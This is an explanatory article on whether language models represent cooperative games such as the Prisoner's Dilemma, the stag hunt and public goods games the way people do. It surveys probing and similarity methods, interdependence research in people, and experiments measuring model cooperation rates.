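# How AI Systems and Humans Represent Cooperative Situations

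## What it means to represent a situation as cooperative

A cooperative situation is one in which two or more parties can each act so that all of them do better than if each pursued only its own gain. Neighbouring farmers who help with each other's harvest are in one, and so are lakeside residents who must all give up fertiliser to keep the water clean. Economists and psychologists study such situations with small games that specify the payoff each player receives for every combination of choices. Large language models, the AI systems that produce text one word at a time, can play the same games, since an experimenter only has to write out the rules and ask for a move. This makes it easy to compare their choices with people's, but it is harder to find out whether they represent the situation as people do. A representation here means a pattern inside a mind, brain or model that carries information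 about something and influences decisions.

Suppose players in a game can either cooperate, which benefits their partner, or defect, which benefits themselves at their partner's expense. A woman plays several rounds with a stranger and cooperates because she expects the stranger to cooperate in return. A language model gets the same rules as text and also cooperates, because one of its options is labeled "Cooperate". Both players make the same choices, but if we rename the options "Circle" and "Square" without changing the payoffs, the model may stop cooperating, while the woman has no reason to play differently.

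Experiments give some support to both halves of this example. In *Quantitative account of social interactions in a mental health care ecosystem*, human participants cooperated at an average rate of 0.61, and their choices were associated with their estimates of how likely their partner was to cooperate. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), three open models played 50 rounds against copies of themselves. All three cooperated in every round when the options were named Cooperate and Defect, but the rate fell to between 36% and 52% when they were named Circle and Square. The label was not the only influence, since the same models defected against a smaller model that kept defecting against them.

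Newer models often behave differently. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that every model tested except GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, defected essentially every time in a single-round version of the game. The example therefore doesn't describe current leading models, but it shows why making the same choice doesn't prove that two players represent the situation the same way. They can choose alike in one condition and differently once someone changes a feature that only one of them relied on.

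### The games and their equilibria

The game in the example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, you get 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If the partner defects, you get 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting pays more in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperating. The same reasoning applies to the partner, but if both follow it, they get 1 each when both could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition, which concerns only the order of the payoffs. In strictly descending order, they must be the payoffs for defecting alone (here 5), mutual cooperation (3), mutual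 defection (1) and cooperating alone (0).

Trusting the partner does not remove the problem. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns 3*p* on average and defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1, which is larger whatever *p* is. Expecting repayment becomes a reason to cooperate only when the game goes on. Against a partner who answers one defection by defecting from then on, you gain 2 points today and lose 2 in every later round, so two further rounds are enough to make the defection a bad bargain. (If both players know which round is the last, the original argument returns for that round.)

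Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) says that one combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first earns the most that player can get against the others' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. In the table, some player can gain by switching alone from every cell except 1, 1. From 3, 3, either player gains 2 by defecting, and from 5, 0, the exploited player gains 1 by defecting. From 1, 1, a player who switches alone loses 1. An equilibrium can therefore be stable even when every player would prefer another outcome, as both players here would prefer 3, 3.

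In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the stag is worth 4 to each, a hare is worth 3, and a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0. Both "stag, stag" and "hare, hare" are equilibria, and hunting stag is the better choice only if a hunter thinks the chance that the other will join is above three quarters.

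The Battle of the Sexes is a coordination game, in which players gain by matching their choices. One player prefers the opera and the other prefers football, but each would rather attend the less favoured event together than the favoured one alone. Going to the opera together and going to football together are both equilibria, and the players must settle on one despite disagreeing about which is better.

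A public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each player may put money into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all players, including free riders who gave nothing. If four players start with 10 coins each and the experimenter doubles the pot, a player gets back only half a coin for each coin they put in. Yet each player finishes with 20 coins if everyone gives everything, and with 10 if nobody gives.

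In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the recipient has no say. Giving cannot be meant to win the recipient's cooperation, so the game isolates generosity. Dictators gave away 28.35% of the sum on average in a meta-analysis of 616 experimental treatments, according to *An experimental study of information transparency and social preferences on donation behaviors*.

Two players who see the same payoff table may be playing different games, because the printed payoffs need not be the ones they care about. Suppose a player feels bad enough about exploiting a cooperative partner to cancel 3 of the 5 points for doing so. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 2 to this player, less than the 3 for cooperating, while cooperating with a defector is still the worst outcome. The payoffs now have the order of a stag hunt, so it makes sense to cooperate if the partner probably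 will. Real players often act as if they had such payoffs. In all its samples, *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* found that people who expected others to contribute more in one-round public goods games, where nobody can reciprocate, also contributed more themselves.

### Three things "perceive" can mean

People who ask whether an AI model perceives a situation as cooperative may be asking about its choices, its judgements, or what goes on inside it. A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others.

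To claim that a model and a person make similar choices, one needs to have both play the same game, with the same payoffs and comparable instructions. Average cooperation rates are a poor basis for the claim, because a rate of 50% can come from a population in which half always cooperate and half never do, or from a single model that chooses at random. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* describes GPT-4o as randomising between the two options. A better test changes the payoffs, the labels and the partner's past behaviour one at a time, and checks whether the model and the person shift in the same direction. The Prisoner's Dilemma also appears so often in print that a model may be recalling an answer from its training data. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for behavioural tests in general. It adds that comparisons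 can also disadvantage models, because human participants often get instructions and practice rounds that models do not.

Humans and models can also be compared on how they judge a situation. Instead of having them play the game, the experimenter asks both how far the players' interests conflict, how much each player depends on the other, and which of several situations resemble one another. Agreement would mean that the model draws the same distinctions as people, at least when asked, but not that those distinctions guide its play. van Duijn and colleagues describe a "knowing-doing gap" between what models state in text and what they do as agents. A model could rate a partner as trustworthy and then defect for reasons unrelated to the rating.

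The hardest claim to support is that similar internal patterns cause the choice in humans and AI systems. An experimenter must first find a pattern inside the model that carries relevant information, such as whether the partner has been cooperating, and then show that changing the pattern changes the choice. van Duijn and colleagues call the first kind of evidence representational and the second mechanistic, and regard mechanistic evidence as the strongest support for a claim about machine cognition. Mechanistic evidence is also the scarcest, because it requires access to a model's internal numbers, which in practice restricts most of the work to small open models. In humans, brain recordings can supply a pattern to compare, but researchers cannot return a person to an earlier state, change one pattern and repeat the same decision.

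None of the three claims implies conscious experience. Even if a model matched people in its play, its ratings and its internal organisation, that would not show whether it feels anything. The evidence on that question is thin. Van Duijn and colleagues find no agreed measure of consciousness to look for inside a model, and they count a model's reports about itself as weak evidence.

### From text to a choice

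A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, the small model that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos examined most closely, has 32 layers. The numbers that the network computes at a given layer are its activations, and researchers look for internal patterns in them.

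A layer does two things. It brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the list at the word "Choose" comes to depend on the payoffs and the history that stood before it, and it carries out a further computation on each list. It adds the result to what was already there instead of replacing it. If *h* is the list of numbers and *F* the computation a layer performs, then

*h*(after the layer) = *h*(before the layer) + *F*(*h*(before the layer)).

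After the last layer, the model converts the list of numbers at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Higher scores become higher probabilities, which the model uses to pick the next token. If the prompt ends by asking for a move, the choice between cooperating and defecting depends on the scores of two words, one for each move.

To find out what the activations contain, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact about the input from the activations at one layer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) follows the typical practice of applying the probe at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, but at an earlier layer. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos trained probes to tell whether a prompt described a partner who had kept cooperating or one who had kept defecting. The probes were right every time, at every layer, but the two researchers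 acknowledge that the task was easy because the histories were uniform.

A successful probe shows that information can be read from the model, but not that the model uses it. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so information that enters early can remain to the end even if no later computation depends on it. The probe is also trained separately, and will use any regularity that improves its accuracy, including one the model doesn't use. It may also detect something other than what its designer intended. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories that actually detects which word is present, and gets the category right because certain words usually belong to certain categories. A probe for "cooperative situation" could fail in the same way if the cooperative prompts contain the word "Cooperate" and the others do not.

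Several experiments have found a gap between the information a probe can recover from a model and the information the model uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies small networks that process strings of nested brackets. Probes could recover how deeply a bracket was nested, yet removing the directions that carried this information had almost no effect on the networks' behavior. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 74% of the cases where the model had just given a wrong one. Guessing would succeed about 2% of the time.

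*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) comes closer to measuring the gap. It starts from a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B and breaks the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites them as a combination of a few features, many of which people can interpret. Only about 12% of the features that mattered most to the probe were also among those the model's answer was most sensitive to. Switching off features from this overlap flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

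A failed probe also does not prove that a model lacks a representation. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping some middle-layer activations between images changed the model's answer, although probes could recover little about the count from those activations. To settle what a model uses, an experimenter has to change its activations and watch how it behaves. The experimenter can delete a pattern, copy one in from another run, or add a chosen direction, which researchers call steering.

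### Comparing systems that share no coordinates

Probes and steering are used within a single system. Comparing a model with a person, or with another model, raises a different problem because the parts of one system may not correspond to the parts of the other. The seventeenth number in a model's activations, for example, has no particular counterpart in a human brain. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by comparing which situations each system represents as similar.

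Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe how to compare the way two systems represent the same items. Researchers record each system's response to every item, which may be a pattern of brain activity, a list of activations or a set of ratings. For each system, they calculate how different the responses are for every pair of items and put the results in a dissimilarity table. They then correlate the two tables. For language models, *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measures the dissimilarity of two sentences as one minus the correlation between their activations, and compares tables by rank correlation, counting each pair once.

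Four situations are enough to see it work. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt, and write each in two versions, one with options named Cooperate and Defect ("words") and one with Circle and Square ("shapes"). Suppose that a person and a model cooperate in all four. The numbers below are invented; 0 means identical and values near 1 mean very different. The person sorts the situations by their payoffs:

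| Person | Dilemma, words | Dilemma, shapes | Stag hunt, words | Stag hunt, shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dilemma, words** | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Dilemma, shapes** | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Stag hunt, words** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Stag hunt, shapes** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

The model sorts them by their labels:

| Model | Dilemma, words | Dilemma, shapes | Stag hunt, words | Stag hunt, shapes |
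|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dilemma, words** | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Dilemma, shapes** | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Stag hunt, words** | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| **Stag hunt, shapes** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Each table has six distinct pairs. Row by row above the diagonal, the person's values are 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and the model's are 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9. The correlation between the two lists is −0.5, even though the person and the model make identical choices.

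The result depends heavily on which situations the experimenter chooses. If the experimenter had used only dilemmas labelled with words and stag hunts labelled with shapes, payoffs and labels would have varied together, the person and the model would have produced the same table, and the correlation would have been 1. A high correlation therefore means little unless the situations distinguish between the explanations being compared.

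What the tables contain matters just as much. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) compared how students and language models rated 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic. Most models' average ratings agreed fairly well with the students', but the tables of which sentences resembled which agreed less. For sarcastic sentences in one condition, the table of the small model Llama-3.2-3B had a correlation of 0.007 with the human one. These tables were built from ratings, so they are evidence about judgements, not activations. Judgements and brain activity differ even in people. Kriegeskorte and Kievit show tables in which a visual area of the brain and people's judgements both separate animate from inanimate things, but the judgements also separate human from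 non-human and natural from man-made.

Tables built from activations have the same weakness as probes, because they show what information is present but not whether the model uses it. Even if the model above had grouped the four games by payoff, as the person did, an experimenter would still have to test whether it used that grouping, by shifting its activations for one game towards those for another and seeing whether its choice changed.

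## How people see cooperative situations

The imaginary person in the last example sorted games by their payoffs, but people outside the laboratory rarely see a payoff table. They have to work out how much they depend on each other and whether they want the same thing. Interdependence theory, which the psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut developed in the 1970s, describes the properties of a situation that people have to work out.

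*Interdependence and Cooperation in Daily Life* (Columbus, Molho and colleagues, 2020) explains the main ways in which situations differ using a couple, Ahmad and Bouke, who each decide whether to clean their home. If neither cares whether the other cleans, they are independent. If each resents the other's idleness and is grateful for the other's help, they are mutually dependent. Their interests correspond if both enjoy cleaning together, and conflict if each would rather rest while the other works. If Bouke feels hurt when Ahmad does nothing, but Ahmad doesn't mind what Bouke does, Ahmad has more power.

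### Taking a payoff table apart

Kelley and Thibaut derived these properties from payoff tables by separating the effect of a player's own choice from the effect of the partner's. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, you average 4 if your partner cooperates and 0.5 if your partner defects, a difference of 3.5. Your own choice makes a difference of only 1.5, since you average 1.5 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. The combination of choices also has a small effect, because you average 2 when they match and 2.5 when they differ.

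Mutual dependence is the share of the variation in your payoff that involves the partner. Kelley and Thibaut calculate it by squaring the three effects:

(3.5² + 0.5²) / (3.5² + 0.5² + 1.5²) = 12.5 / 14.75 ≈ 0.85.

The two players have shares of the same size, so they have equal power, whereas in a dictator game the dictator has all the power.

The correlation between the two players' payoffs measures their conflict of interests. It ranges from −1, where one player always gains as the other loses, to +1, where they gain and lose together. The payoffs in the four cells are 3 and 3, 0 and 5, 5 and 0, and 1 and 1, so each player averages 2.25. Multiplying the two players' deviations from that average in each cell and adding the results gives −10.25. Each player's squared deviations add up to 14.75. Dividing −10.25 by 14.75 gives a correlation of about −0.69.

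In a stag hunt where a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 2 and hunting stag alone earns nothing, the correlation between the two hunters' payoffs is +0.5. A hunter's own choice doesn't change their average payoff, because stag and hare both average 2. Their payoff depends instead on the partner's choice and on whether the two choices match. Kelley and Thibaut treated this need to match as a further dimension, coordination.

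The correlation depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. If the hare is worth 3, as in the version of the stag hunt described earlier, the correlation falls to 0, although the game has the same two equilibria.

### The Situational Interdependence Scale

In *How do people think about interdependence?*, Gerpott, Balliet and colleagues (2018) tested whether people notice the properties of a payoff table. They began with the four dimensions above and two that Kelley and other researchers added later. One, future interdependence, is how much behaviour now affects later dealings with the same person. The other, information certainty, is how well both people know what the other wants and how their actions affect each other.

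The researchers wrote 242 statements about situations, and ten experts on the theory helped them cut the list to 72. In four surveys, nearly 1,200 Americans described a recent situation from their own lives and rated how well the statements fitted it. The final questionnaire, the Situational Interdependence Scale, has 30 items, six for each of five dimensions: mutual dependence, power, conflict, future interdependence and information certainty. For example, agreeing with "What satisfies me also satisfies the other" lowers the conflict score.

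The researchers dropped coordination after its statements failed to measure it reliably. People who agreed with statements describing high coordination also tended to agree with statements describing low coordination, and even the experts had trouble classifying them. Columbus and colleagues suggest that people may notice coordination but find it hard to put into words. The statements about power also failed at first, so the researchers replaced them with plain questions, such as who had the most control, and these worked.

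To check that the ratings reflected something in the situations, Gerpott and colleagues had 514 people describe a situation that was high or low on one dimension. Six trained assistants then rated the descriptions. Across all the situations, the correlation between the assistants' ratings and the participants' own ranged from 0.29 for future interdependence to 0.61 for conflict. The five dimensions partly overlap in ordinary life. In one survey, mutual dependence and future interdependence correlated at 0.72, probably because people depend most on those they will meet again. In an experiment with strangers who would never meet again, the correlation was only 0.20.

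That experiment also linked the scale to behaviour. Gerpott and colleagues assigned 280 people to play either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a dictator game once. In both games, the participant had 100 lottery tickets and could give any number to a partner, who received double that number. The partner had the same choice only in the Prisoner's Dilemma. People rated the dictator game higher on conflict (3.25 against 2.66 on a five-point scale) and much higher on their own power (4.45 against 2.96), as the theory predicts.

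The five interdependence ratings together explained 32% of the variance in how many tickets people gave, and nearly all of that came from perceived conflict. DIAMONDS, an existing questionnaire that covers eight qualities of situations in general, such as whether they are pleasant or threatening, explained 11%. Adding the interdependence ratings to DIAMONDS explained a further 24%.

The participants filled in the scale after making their decision, so some who had kept their tickets may have called the situation a conflict to justify their choice. This probably isn't the whole explanation. In *Subjective Interdependence and Prosocial Behaviour*, Columbus and Molho (2021) review a later experiment that manipulated how much conflict people perceived, and conclude that perception at least partly causes behaviour.

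### Ordinary life and laboratory games

Columbus and colleagues used a short version of the scale to find out which kinds of situations people encounter most often. Their first study followed 278 people in 139 Dutch couples, and their second followed 284 other people. Participants received a message seven times a day for a week and described the last situation they had experienced, with their partner in the first study and with anyone in the second. The researchers collected 6,766 reports in the first study and 7,248 in the second.

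Few of the situations looked like a Prisoner's Dilemma to the people in them. Participants rated conflict above the midpoint of the scale in 7.25% of situations with a romantic partner and 9.45% of situations with people in general. They usually saw power as equal and mutual dependence as moderate. They perceived more conflict with strangers than with partners or friends, but the average for strangers was still only 2.41 out of 5. Participants rated the situations after they knew how they had turned out, so a good outcome may have made people's interests seem more compatible than they had been.

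When both partners reported on the same event, they only partly agreed. Their ratings correlated at 0.30 for conflict, 0.27 for power and 0.15 for mutual dependence. Columbus and colleagues also report an overall agreement of 0.81 across all the items, but much of that arises because most situations are alike. Agreement fell to 0.33 after they removed what was typical of situations in general.

The second group also played four one-round games in the laboratory, with options called A and B, and rated each game before learning any outcome. Two of the games are new here. In Chicken, each player does best by standing firm while the other gives way, but both get their worst outcome if both stand firm. In the Maximizing Difference game, a player always earns more by cooperating, so the only reason to defect is to end up ahead of the partner. The table ranks a player's outcomes from 4 (best) to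 1 (worst) and shows each game's average conflict rating and the correlation between the two players' payoffs.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only you defect | Only you cooperate | Both defect | Payoff correlation | Rated conflict (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | −0.8 | 3.23 |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | +0.2 | 3.20 |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | +0.2 | 2.25 |
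| Maximizing Difference | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | +0.8 | 2.12 |

When people judge conflict, they group Chicken with the Prisoner's Dilemma rather than with the stag hunt, even though the correlation is similar for Chicken and the stag hunt. In both Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's best outcome comes from exploiting a cooperative partner. In the stag hunt, the only danger is that the partner won't trust the player enough to join in. Columbus and colleagues conclude that people's sense of conflict responds more to the possibility of exploitation than to that of distrust. People's judgments therefore depend on the payoffs, but not in the way the theory's formula does.

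### The games people construct

Rating scales measure dimensions that the researchers chose in advance. Nir Halevy, a researcher at Stanford's business school, and his colleagues Chou and Murnighan instead gave people an empty payoff table and had them fill it in to represent a conflict. A player can rank four outcomes in 24 ways, so two players' rankings allow 24 × 24 = 576 tables. More than 70% of people produced one of the four games above. Researchers call these recurring games "conflict templates" and usually call the stag hunt "Assurance" in this context.

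In an interview with Krakovsky (2013), Halevy traced the pattern to people's assumptions that they will be better off if the other side cooperates and that whatever matters to them also matters to the other side. Taken strictly, these two assumptions leave exactly four games. If both sides have the same priorities, one player's ranking of the outcomes determines the other's, which reduces the 576 possible payoff tables to 24. If a player's two best outcomes are also the two in which the partner cooperates, the best pair can be ordered in two ways and the worst pair in two ways, which gives the four rankings in the rows of the table.

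More recent evidence supports the idea of templates but suggests that they are less dominant. Steinmann (2026), in *Constructing Conflict Templates*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, had 268 people invent a conflict of their own and evaluate its outcomes. About half of them (50.7%) built one of the four games:

| Game | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Assurance (stag hunt) | 32.5% |
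| Chicken | 9.0% |
| Maximizing Difference | 5.6% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3.7% |
| Any other structure | 49.3% |

Only ten people built a Prisoner's Dilemma, although it is the most famous game in game theory and 59% of the sample said they had some knowledge of the field. The 50.7% figure depends on a generous count that groups games by their dominant strategies and equilibria. When Steinmann required the exact order of payoffs, 12.7% of the tables matched. Both figures are well above what random filling would produce (about 5% and 0.7%), but people describing a conflict they have just made up should easily do better than random.

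Participants who entered numbers in payoff tables produced more competitive games than those who described each outcome in a sentence and ranked the sentences. On an index that is higher when the players' interests agree more, the tables averaged about 0.23 and the ranked sentences about 0.47. The format explained only around 3% of the variation, and the comparison has flaws. Of those who ranked sentences, 38 had described two different outcomes in identical words, so their rankings were ambiguous. The difference is still a reason for caution about Halevy's result, which came from payoff tables. Steinmann suggests that a table draws attention to trade-offs between the players, while sentences preserve more of the story.

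Scores on the same index also varied with the subject of the conflict. Scenarios about relationships averaged 0.63 and moral or political ones averaged −0.22, although each group contained only about 20 people.

### How much people differ

Social value orientation is the weight a person gives to other people's outcomes. Gerpott et al. and Steinmann each measured it with six choices about dividing money with a stranger, which they converted into an angle. Someone near 0 degrees considers only their own payoff, and someone near 45 degrees weighs both payoffs equally. Gerpott et al.'s American sample averaged 26 degrees and Steinmann's mostly German and Austrian sample averaged 29, both with a standard deviation of 13.

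Just as guilt about exploiting a partner can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt, differences of this size could change which game a person is playing. Kelley and Thibaut called the payoffs that a person acts on "effective", as opposed to the "given" ones. Suppose that a player values an outcome at their own payoff plus some fraction of the partner's. The same Prisoner's Dilemma then becomes:

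| Weight on partner's payoff | Both cooperate | Only you defect | Only you cooperate | Both defect | Same order as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Chicken |
| 0.8 | 5.4 | 5 | 4 | 1.8 | Maximizing Difference |

The game changes at weights of one quarter and two thirds. The average American participant's angle corresponds roughly to a weight of 0.5, and an angle one standard deviation higher to 0.8. An angle one standard deviation lower corresponds to a little over 0.2, at which the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. By this estimate, participants within one standard deviation of the average would face three different games in the same payoff table.

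The measured effects are much weaker than the arithmetic suggests. Gerpott and colleagues found that people with a more prosocial orientation perceived less conflict, but the correlation was only −0.21. In Steinmann's data, more prosocial people built slightly more harmonious games, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when he excluded 25 people whose six choices were inconsistent. Columbus and Molho report that broad personality traits also correlate only weakly with perceived interdependence, with every correlation below 0.20.

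People still have fairly stable habits of perception. Gerpott and colleagues surveyed 330 Dutch people twice, about twelve days apart, asking them to rate a different situation each time. Stable differences between people accounted for 36% to 39% of the variance in perceived conflict, and the particular situation accounted for about 55%. Stable differences accounted for only about 12% of the variance in perceived power. Columbus and Molho infer that something other than broad personality must be shaping these habits, but leave open what it is.

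Politics and experience may help explain why people see the same situation differently. *Perceiving intergroup conflict* (2006) found that whether people saw a conflict as Chicken, Assurance or a Prisoner's Dilemma was associated with their party, voting, religiosity and national identification. In surveys of thousands of employees that Halevy described to Krakovsky, most said they did best when both sides cooperated, but about 15% said they did best by exploiting the other's cooperation. Over twelve weeks, people with this competitive view encountered more hostility at work, and those who encountered hostility became more likely to hold the view.

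These studies tested only people, but the same materials could be given to language models for a direct comparison. A model that judged conflict from the correlation between payoffs would rate Chicken like the stag hunt, whereas people rate it like the Prisoner's Dilemma. For the template task, the human result to match is the whole distribution of answers. A model that produced an Assurance game every time would give the most common human answer but differ from two thirds of Steinmann's participants.

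## People and language models in the same games

When a model plays a game, it can match people's average behaviour but miss the range, as it can when it invents a game. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, tested for this by putting language models into an experiment that people had already played. In the original experiment, published in 2012, participants played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in one of two networks. One was a regular lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with 2 to 16 neighbours each.

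Players made one choice per round, which applied to all their neighbours, and earned the following from each neighbour:

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 7 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 10 | 0 |

Against a defector, both choices earn nothing. Defecting is therefore only weakly dominant, meaning it never earns less than cooperating, and it earns more only when neighbours cooperate. With four cooperating neighbours, a player earns 28 by cooperating and 40 by defecting. The equilibria also change, because a cooperator who faces a defector can't gain by switching. Every cell of the two-player game except mutual cooperation is now a Nash equilibrium.

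Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues had nine open models play this game with instructions adapted from the human experiment. The prompt called the options green and brown, told each model that its neighbours were human, and, from the second round on, listed the previous round's choices and earnings. The models cooperated at very different rates. Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. Among nine models, one was likely to come fairly close to the human average, so the match is weak evidence that Llama 4 plays like a person.

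Llama 4 did reproduce some human patterns that were not criteria for selecting it. Cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as it had among people, and the shape of the network made little difference. The next table shows the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated, with the standard deviation across players in brackets. In the "reshuffled" conditions, players got new neighbours every round.

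| Condition | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
| Varied network | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
| Lattice, reshuffled | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
| Varied network, reshuffled | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

On the lattice, a person one standard deviation above the average cooperated in 54% of rounds, and a person one below in 20%. For copies of Llama 4, the range was only 36% to 22%. This narrow spread is unsurprising, because the copies differ only through chance and their neighbours' behaviour. Varying the randomness of the model's output did not widen the spread, and a second model, Qwen3, also had a narrow one. The spread came close to the human one only on the fixed varied network, perhaps because copies with 2 neighbours received quite different prompts from copies with 16.

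The researchers also ranked people and copies separately from least to most cooperative and measured the average gap between those at the same rank. On the lattice, the gap was 0.101. It was 0.085 when they replaced the copies with simulated players who all cooperated at random with the same probability, set to the human average. These random players came closer to people than Llama 4 did in three of the four conditions, although they had the advantage of starting from the right average.

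### Similar averages from different rules

A stricter test is to compare conditional cooperation, the probability that a player cooperates given what the player and the neighbours did last round. Among people, this probability changed roughly linearly with the share of cooperating neighbours, and the line depended on whether the player had just cooperated or defected. Llama 4's probabilities also depended on the neighbours, but often more steeply and not linearly. On the lattice, they differed from the human values by an average of 39 percentage points after the player had cooperated and 22 points after the player had defected. After a defection, the model's probability of cooperating also changed in the opposite direction from people's as more neighbours cooperated.

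Two published figures give a rough idea of where the rules diverge. On the lattice, people repeated their previous choice 64.0% of the time and Llama 4 did so 57.9% of the time. Over a long game, players must switch from cooperating to defecting about as often as they switch back. Combined with the average cooperation rates, this implies:

| Chance of cooperating next | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
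| After cooperating | 51% | 28% |
| After defecting | 28% | 30% |

People were much more likely to cooperate if they had just cooperated, but this made almost no difference for Llama 4, even though the prompt included the model's own last choice. People and the model started cooperating at nearly the same rate but differed in how often they continued, so average cooperation rates of 37% and 29% can look similar even though the rules behind them differ.

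Part of the human gap could come from stable differences between people. If each person had a fixed rate of cooperation, with the spread found in the experiment, those who had just cooperated would mostly be the more cooperative people. They would cooperate again about 45% of the time, compared with about 32% for those who had not just cooperated. The actual gap is larger, so people probably also tended to repeat their choices or to respond to cooperation around them.

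Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues next replaced some copies of Llama 4 with players that chose at random, because some of the original participants may have played that way. They concentrate on a mixture with 20% random players, but their supplementary results come closest to people when about half the players or slightly more are random. With 60% random players, the gap between lined-up players fell from 0.101 to 0.039, and the error after cooperating fell from 39 points to about 6. After a defection, the mixture was still off by 11 points. The closer match doesn't show that most people chose at random. People who had just cooperated did so again about half the time, and a random player cooperates half the time whatever happened before, so random players can match that rate even if people had other reasons for their choices.

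The comparison has a flaw that may have hurt the model. Its prompt covered only the previous round, while people could remember earlier ones.

### Twenty-five models and their endgames

Other models follow rules quite unlike Llama 4's. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games and recorded 826,990 decisions. The prompts described the payoffs in words, labelled the options with neutral letters, gave the full history and stated the number of rounds.

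Ten of the games tested cooperation: four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, three public goods games and three others, including one in which players harvest a shared resource that collapses if they take too much. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso sometimes calls these Prisoner's Dilemma rates, but they pool all ten games.

The models were much more alike in games of competition and coordination than in games of cooperation. Affonso measures how much they differ with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. It was 0.06 for how often models coordinated and 0.11 for how many steps ahead they reasoned in games that reward outguessing others. The same calculation for the 25 cooperation rates gives about 0.5. Those rates average 39%, close to the 37% that Affonso cites for people in single-round Prisoner's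 Dilemmas. But the games are not the same, and few of the models cooperated at a rate near the average.

A cooperation rate also depends on a player's partners. Sixteen mostly smaller models played each other and scripted opponents, while the nine frontier models played only scripted opponents, once per condition. A player that defects also provokes its partners to defect more. As a result, Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds and GPT-5 Nano's in only 31%. With the same rule but GPT-5 Nano's mix of partners, Opus 4.6 would have cooperated about 32% of the time, less than half its actual rate.

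It is fairer to compare what each model did after the same event. All figures are percentages.

| Model | After partner cooperates | After partner defects | Round 9 | Round 10 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

The gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano remains in this comparison, so their partners don't fully explain it. Oddly, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a partner defected (22.2% of rounds) than after a partner cooperated (14.3%).

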